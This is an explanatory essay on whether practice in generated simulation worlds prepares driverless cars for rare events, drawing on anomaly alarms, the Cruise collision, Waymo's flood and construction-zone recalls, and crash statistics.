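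When it has only one sensor, the agent measures how badly the world model reconstructs the current picture. If the error is more than five standard deviations from its normal average, the agent first tries to clean up the picture. If that fails, it ignores the picture and relies on the world model's prediction. In a four-lane driving task in CARLA, this method scored higher than the alternatives under every type of corruption tested.

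This is good evidence that prediction error can reveal a broken sensor, but an agent that meets an unfamiliar event needs to act on its sensor data, not discard it. If an elephant steps into the road, the front camera will correctly show something the agent did not predict. An agent that discards the picture and relies on its prediction of an empty road will drive towards the elephant. The method would have to distinguish a fault from an event, perhaps by checking whether the camera and lidar agree. Zollicoffer and colleagues did not test unfamiliar objects or events. They suggest that an agent could respond to corrupted data cautiously, for example by pulling over.

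Surprise also differs from unfamiliarity. A child running into the road is surprising even if the car has been trained for that event. An unfamiliar object, such as a sofa lying in the road, may be surprising only when it first comes into view, because a world model can easily predict that it will stay still. And if the world model has learned from far more video than the driving policy, it may predict an elephant's movements well even though the policy has not learned how to respond to them. Developers would therefore need one alarm for situations the policy has not been trained on and another for events the world model fails to predict.

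### How many alarms are real

Even a very good alarm will mostly be wrong if real surprises are rare enough. Suppose a car meets one every 50,000 miles, as in the imaginary fleets above, and that its monitor catches 99% of them but also raises a false alarm every 1,000 miles. In 50,000 miles, it will raise 0.99 real alarms on average and 50 false ones. The proportion that are real is

0.99 / (0.99 + 50) ≈ 2%.

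Over 200 million miles, the fleet would catch 3,960 surprises, miss 40 and respond to 200,000 false alarms.

A false alarm every 1,000 miles is already a demanding standard. If errors followed a normal distribution, only about one ordinary frame in 3.5 million would exceed the limit of five standard deviations on the high side. A camera that takes ten frames a second would take that many in 97 hours, so at 30 miles per hour it would raise a false alarm about every 2,900 miles on average. Real errors are unlikely to follow a normal distribution so far from the average, and low sun or a dirty lens could make false alarms much more common.

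Whether 2% is good enough depends on the fallback. With about 50 false alarms for every real one, a fallback is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents in a real surprise is more than 50 times the harm it causes when nothing is wrong. Easing off the accelerator for a few seconds probably meets this condition, but braking hard on a motorway may not, because the car behind could hit the braking car.

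Developers could therefore let a weak alarm trigger a mild response and reserve stronger responses for alarms that persist. They could also require alarms from two monitors. If a second monitor also caught 99% of surprises and confirmed only one in 100 of the first monitor's false alarms, the pair would catch 98% of surprises, and about two thirds of their joint alarms would be real. This calculation assumes that the monitors make independent mistakes, but two monitors that use the same camera may both mistake a reflection for an obstacle.

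A human assistant who has to check each alarm may start to dismiss them too quickly if there are 50 false alarms for every real one. An event that affects a whole city, such as a power cut, can also make many cars request human help at once.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

Even a correct alarm does not identify the safe response. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco struck a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

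Cruise (2024) commissioned an investigation and filed the report with California's regulator. The report included a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which found no broken hardware or software faults that could have contributed to the incident. In the last second before the impact, the car's software only intermittently classified the woman as a pedestrian. But it detected that something occupied the space ahead, and it began to brake and steer away a quarter of a second before hitting her. Its collision-response rules treated any object that was not a vehicle as if it might be a person, which is how an agent should treat something it cannot identify.

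The software selected the wrong fallback. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors that the collision system relied on detected only the woman's raised leg. The software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, and classified the impact as a side collision. The car's rules called for an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but for a stop in the outermost lane after a side collision. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled a lane edge, so the software treated the position as unacceptable. The car moved off about a twentieth of a second after stopping.

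Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) argues that the car should at least have needed permission from Cruise's remote staff before moving again. The staff connected to the car when it was already partway through the manoeuvre.

The car finally stopped because the woman's body made one wheel turn differently from the others. The software classified this as a loss of driving ability and did not recognise that anyone was underneath, although her lower legs were visible to one of the side cameras throughout. Koopman notes that if the car had not stopped, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. A simple check on whether the car was moving as expected therefore limited the harm, but it took effect about four seconds after the car had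 moved off.

It is less clear whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that the car would have had to begin braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, which was about when she landed in its lane. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman thinks the same calculation shows that a car with fast enough reactions could have stopped in time. He adds that the car had been tracking both the woman and the Nissan and could have slowed down earlier because of the danger in the next lane.

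### No fallback is safe everywhere

Engineers call the state a car tries to reach after a failure a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term only means a stable stop that is supposed to reduce the risk of a crash, and the risk need not be minimal. Every common fallback has exceptions. For example, pulling over is often safer than blocking a lane, but in San Francisco it was more dangerous.

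| Fallback | Why it often helps | Where it could be dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Gives the car more time to react | In fast traffic with poor visibility |
| Stop in the lane | Avoids unplanned movement | On a railway crossing or beside a fire |
| Pull over | Clears the road for others | With a person under or beside the car |
| Ask a human | Adds knowledge the car lacks | When the car must act within a second |

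Cruise ranked five responses to malfunctions by how well the car could still drive, from finishing the day's work to stopping quickly in the lane. That ranking makes sense when the car is faulty, but in an unforeseen event the car may drive well while its model of the surroundings is wrong. To choose a fallback, the car must understand the situation well enough to tell which exceptions apply. Caution therefore reduces the need to understand unfamiliar events but does not remove it.

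### Practising the choice of fallback

Generated worlds could help with this choice because a simulator can replay the same moment with a different response. After a generated collision, for example, the car could stay where it is in one run and pull over in another. Because there are only a few fallbacks to compare, the simulator mainly has to rank them correctly, which is easier than predicting exactly how much harm each would do.

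The practice should include situations that look the same to the car but differ in something it can't detect, such as whether a person is underneath it or has fallen clear. An agent trained on both cases would have to find a response that works reasonably well without knowing which is true. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone is underneath, in which case moving would cause 100 units of harm, and that staying put causes one unit by blocking the lane. Moving would cause five units of harm on average, so the car should stay put. If a fire beside the car raised the harm from staying to 50 units, it should move.

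In the simplest cases, developers can write a rule, such as that a car must not move after hitting a person until a human has checked, and don't need generated worlds. Practice in those worlds would be most useful for exceptions such as the fire, which are hard to list in advance. It could also teach an agent to act on clues it already has, since reasoning models sometimes describe a hazard correctly but still drive on. The legs in the side camera were such a clue, and a generator could produce many versions of it. The drag on the wheel would have to come from a physics engine, because a generator of camera and lidar data does not produce wheel-speed readings.

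The evidence that this would work is indirect. ReSim's predictions helped Yang and colleagues choose between two driving policies, but the options did not include stopping to ask for help. Google DeepMind's simulator for a two-armed robot put test conditions in roughly the right order, but those conditions were changes to the scene, not responses to an emergency. Neither study trained an agent to choose among fallbacks or tested one on a kind of emergency excluded from its training.

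Such training would also need many uneventful drives with false alarms. If half the alarms in training are real, stopping is worthwhile whenever a stop for a real alarm prevents more harm than a stop for a false one causes. On the road, where perhaps 2% of alarms are real, each stop for a real alarm would have to prevent far more harm to justify the false ones. Developers would have to correct for this difference, using estimates of how often surprises occur on real roads.

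## What driverless cars on public roads have shown

Driverless cars on public roads meet events that no developer chose, so their performance there tests both the modest claim and the strong one. But this is a poor experiment, because companies seldom disclose which events their cars have practised in simulation, and there is usually no fleet without that practice for comparison. Accident records can still show what kind of mistake a car made, and so whether practice in a generated world might have helped.

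### A flooded road in San Antonio

In February 2026, Waymo's examples of generated scenes included a flooded street. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down and drove in. The water swept it into a creek, according to Claims Journal (2026). The rain was heavy but not unheard of. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reported 4.42 inches at the city's airport, the third-wettest April day on record there.

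Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, one of its cars had detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and continued at reduced speed. Waymo described the defect as a tendency, on faster roads, to "slow but not stop" after detecting such water. It left the space for the cause blank on the form.

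As in the Cruise collision, the software had detected that something was wrong but did not choose a safe fallback. It did not need to measure the water exactly to choose correctly. If driving into impassable water would do 1,000 times as much harm as an unnecessary detour, a car should turn back whenever there is more than about a one in 1,000 chance that the water is impassable.

Neither the recall report nor Waymo's February announcement shows whether the cars had practiced in generated floods, so the accident does not show that such practice failed. The cars may never have trained on a generated flood. They may have trained on floods that were easier to drive through than real ones, which would count against premise 3, or learned the right response in simulation and not applied it on the road, which would count against premise 4. The case does show that a company's ability to generate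 an event is no evidence that its cars can handle it.

Waymo also had real floods to learn from. Government Technology, a trade publication, reported that Waymo's cars had already become stuck in floodwater in Phoenix with passengers on board, including during a storm the previous September. Nobody was hurt. Flooding was a rare event that Waymo could identify in advance and had already encountered, so the San Antonio accident tests only the modest claim.

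### Keeping cars away from water

On the day of the accident, Waymo restricted when and where its cars could drive, using weather controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads that might flood. It called this an interim remedy and told the regulator it was still developing the final one.

A restriction of this kind can work even if the cars drive no better, but it depends on a warning. On 20 May, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, and an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road and got stuck. Waymo said the flooding had begun before any flash-flood advisory, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). One of the newspaper's staff spent two and a half hours on a journey that normally takes 20 minutes, because her Waymo got stuck three times. Waymo said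 that only one car had needed recovery and that "a handful" of others had been delayed, according to the newspaper's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026).

Waymo resumed service in San Antonio in September. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reported that the company had improved the cars' ability to detect floodwater and change route, and had adjusted its weather alerts to react faster. KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026) also mentioned updates for detecting floodwater. Neither outlet identified these changes as the final remedy for the recall. The car in April had detected the water, so better detection alone would not correct the fault described in the recall report, but planning a different route might.

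On 18 November heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco, and this time Waymo cars stood still in the water and blocked traffic. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) described them as seemingly "unable (or unwilling)" to drive through it. The published videos do not show whether the software stopped the cars or the water disabled them. If the software stopped them, it avoided the mistake made in San Antonio but blocked the road; otherwise, the cars repeated that mistake.

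Five days later Waymo suspended its Bay Area service before a series of forecast storms. "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads," the company wrote, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Suspending a whole fleet is probably a good fallback for storms, but it cannot help with a sinkhole, which comes without a forecast.

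### Closed freeway lanes

Construction zones are much more common than floods, so developers have plenty of real ones to learn from, but Waymo's cars have still had repeated trouble with them. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June, and its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 events. On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

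Waymo said that in the Bay Area events its software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. Generated scenes could help with either fault. A developer could vary the spacing of the cones to improve recognition, and combine a closed lane with a swerving truck to teach the car which danger matters more. As in San Antonio, the record does not show whether Waymo's cars had practised such scenes.

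Seven similar mistakes in one day also show how a fleet differs from the same number of human drivers. If one person misreads a row of cones, the next may read it correctly, but cars that run the same software can repeat a mistake until someone stops them.

Waymo updated the software between 16 and 29 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, changed the priorities and made cars slow down when they might be in such a zone. The company also used better information about planned roadworks and made more remote assistance available. Because Waymo made so many changes at once, nobody could have known whether simulation was responsible if the problem had gone away.

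In November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, three cars had entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV said these incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action. Waymo then took its cars off freeways throughout the United States and filed another recall over closed lanes, for which it was still working on a remedy. It reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

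These incidents show that the June repair was incomplete, though it may still have helped. Measuring its effect would require counts of the construction zones the cars passed correctly before and after the update. Three wrong entries in 1,000 encounters would be alarming, while three in a million would be a much better record, though road workers would still be in danger.

Waymo's cars have had a similar problem with school buses. The company updated its software in November 2025 after cars had driven past stopped buses with flashing red lights. NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into whether the update worked, because most of the reported incidents came after it, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The number of reports may exaggerate the failure, since the fleet was also growing and people may have been watching more closely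 for violations.

All of these events had been foreseen, but they still count slightly against premise 5. A policy that has trouble applying what it learned at one construction site to another seems unlikely to apply it to something nobody has thought of.

A less obvious event led to another recall in November. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that a Waymo car was following a police officer's directions when something temporarily hid the officer from view, and a collision followed. Developers know about traffic officers and blocked views, but they could easily leave the combination off a list. A program could find this kind of event by combining familiar things at random, if it also had a reliable way to judge that the car's response was wrong.

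### Thousands of dark traffic lights

On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for a human to confirm that it is safe to go. By Waymo's count, they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the cars sent so many requests at about the same time that a backlog built up, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

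The backlog can grow suddenly. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 assistants each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, the cars rarely wait long, but at 60 the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After an hour, 1,200 cars would be waiting, and the next car to request help would wait half an hour, even though every car was behaving as its developers intended.

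Waymo introduced these confirmation requests early in its deployment and reports that they worked in smaller power cuts. To find the problem, developers would have had to simulate the whole fleet and the people who assist it, because testing one car at one dark junction, in a generated world or a real one, would not have revealed it. A short program that counted requests and answers would have been enough, without realistic pictures, if someone had thought to test what would happen when thousands of lights failed together.

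Waymo's figures are some evidence that cars can handle a rare event their developers have prepared them for. However, the company did not publish how many crossings went wrong or how many cars got stuck, and the preparation may not have involved generated worlds. Waymo had foreseen dark traffic lights and had met small power cuts, but had not adapted its procedure to the size of its fleet, so this power cut was neither entirely new to the company nor one it had fully prepared for.

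Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out with fewer requests for help. That prepares them for the next power cut, but it may do less for other events that affect many cars at once. Disabled Waymo cars were probably partly to blame for severe congestion in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, according to SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026). The mayor then asked the state for rules on driverless taxis during large events and emergencies.

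### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Recalls cover only failures, so a fair assessment also has to count the miles driven without incident. In September 2026, Waymo published a comparison with human drivers covering more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through the end of June. It estimated that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, including 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death and 93% fewer that involved pedestrians.

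Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. If that is an 82% reduction, human drivers would have had about 1,026 and Waymo's cars had about 185, or one every 1.5 million miles. With 185 crashes, chance alone could put the reduction anywhere between about 79% and 85%. The figure for human drivers adds more uncertainty, because people don't report many minor crashes to the police and the result depends on which drivers and roads one compares.

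Two independent analyses by the Los Angeles Times are consistent with Waymo's claim, but neither compares its cars with human drivers. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, based on the newspaper's analysis of federal data. The other analysis found that the vast majority of incidents involving Waymo cars injured nobody, but most minor collisions between human drivers injure nobody either.

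Even if the 82% figure is exactly right, it does not measure the effect of simulation. Waymo's cars have lidar, detailed maps and remote assistants, and they never drive drunk or tired. By December 2025, two months before the company presented its world model, they had driven more than 100 million miles. Waymo also withdraws its cars from some of the hardest conditions. If they stay parked during a storm, the fleet's average is little evidence of how they would drive in one.

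Testing directly on the road whether practice in generated worlds prevents crashes would take a great deal of driving. If the practice prevented one injury crash in ten, a company would need to drive about 2.2 billion miles with software that had this practice, and as many with software that had not, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The total is about 16 times the distance in Waymo's comparison.

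### What an absence of events can prove

An average describes the rarest events even less well, because most of them have not happened yet. The rule of three gives a limit on how common such an event could be. If a kind of event occurs at random at an average rate of *λ* per mile, the probability of meeting none in *N* miles is

e^(−*λN*).

This probability falls to 5% when *λN* equals −ln 0.05, which is about 3. So if a fleet has driven *N* miles without meeting an event of that kind, the upper limit on the event's rate is about 3/*N* per mile, at 95% confidence.

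After 200 million miles without an event, the limit is one per 67 million miles, so a fleet that drives 200 million miles a year could still average up to three such events a year. After 270 million miles, the limit is one per 90 million. A fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, at this level of confidence, that it at least matches the human average of about one per 100 million miles.

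Like the Good-Turing estimate, the rule assumes that events are independent and conditions do not change. If a software update makes the earlier record irrelevant and the new version has driven only 10 million miles, the limit rises to one event per 3.3 million miles.

The rule of three fails for "all the kinds of event we have not seen", because a fleet has by definition met none of these, however common they are as a group. In the imaginary world B, types still unseen after 200 million miles would together turn up about once every 51,000 miles. The rule would give an upper limit of one per 67 million miles, which is too low by a factor of about 1,300. The rule works only if developers name the kind of event before they look at the record. For kinds they have not named, they need a method such as the Good-Turing estimate.

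### Does anyone need to exhaust the long tail?

The recalls suggest that a fix for a known event may fail when the details change. Critics instead interpret them as signs that new surprises will keep occurring without end. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) concluded that the unpredictability of the real world could hold back the spread of robotaxis. This resembles Koopman's heavy-tail argument that fixing surprises one at a time may never make a car safe enough. But floods, roadworks and school buses are poor evidence for this view, because all of them were already known events.

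Waymo describes its recalls as "standard steps" in refining its technology as it expands, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. This is plausible for faults that stay fixed, but less so for construction zones, over which the company has had to issue a second recall within six months. Developers also try to keep cars out of conditions they cannot handle, which worked before the November storms but not in Atlanta in May.

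Waymo's strongest counterargument is its crash record. A car can be safer than a human driver without handling every situation, and Waymo's roughly 185 injury crashes include any that happened in strange situations. If Waymo's figures are right, its cars prevent about 3,100 injury crashes per billion miles. An unforeseen event that occurred once in a billion miles would have to cause about 3,100 injury crashes to cancel that benefit. This seems possible only if something struck much of a large fleet at once, such as a faulty update or a deliberate attack.

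However, this argument supports deploying the cars, not either claim about generated worlds. It also averages the risks of people who face different dangers. A road worker behind a row of cones gains little from a lower average risk if the cars are worse than human drivers at recognising the cones.

### Who should write the test

A test of the strong claim needs events that the developers did not think of. If they write the test themselves, it can contain only events that they could also have put into training. Even an honest team that had never considered thousands of traffic lights failing together would leave that event out of both the training and the test, and the car would pass.

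People outside the training effort would therefore have to write the scenarios and keep them secret. They could draw on what firefighters, road workers and insurers have seen. They would need to decide in advance which responses count as safe, and include harmless oddities so that a car could not pass by stopping for everything. They should also stage the scenes physically or use a simulator unrelated to the company's, because a test that shared the company's generator could repeat its mistakes and fail to reveal them.

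The company would submit two versions of its software that differed only in their generated practice, to isolate the effect of that practice. If the practice reduced failures from 30% to 20% of scenarios, about 300 scenarios would usually be enough to detect the difference. Answering the same question on the road would take billions of miles because so few miles contain anything unusual.

The testers could use each scenario only once, since developers who learn why their car failed can train on that event. They would also have to limit the number of attempts. A car that fails 5% of scenarios has a 36% chance of passing a test of 20 without a mistake, and an 89% chance of doing so at least once in five attempts with new scenarios each time.

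Outsiders writing such a test would also miss some events. The test would not give a crash rate, because nobody knows how often their scenarios occur on real roads. By the rule of three, a car that passed all 300 scenarios could still fail up to 1% of others like them.

No public test of this kind appears to exist for driverless cars. Waymo reviews its own software before deployment and has published the criteria it uses. The California DMV must approve a manufacturer's application before the company deploys a driverless car on public roads. NHTSA began its inquiries into how driverless cars behave around school buses after the cars had made mistakes in traffic. The University of Michigan's track tests come closer because outside researchers run them, but their virtual vehicles create dangerous traffic, not floods or hidden police officers.

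California's freeway ban gives officials a chance to try something similar on a small scale. The DMV will consider lifting the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. Waymo can prepare for the first two, but officials could choose the other situations themselves, using scenes that Waymo has not seen in advance.
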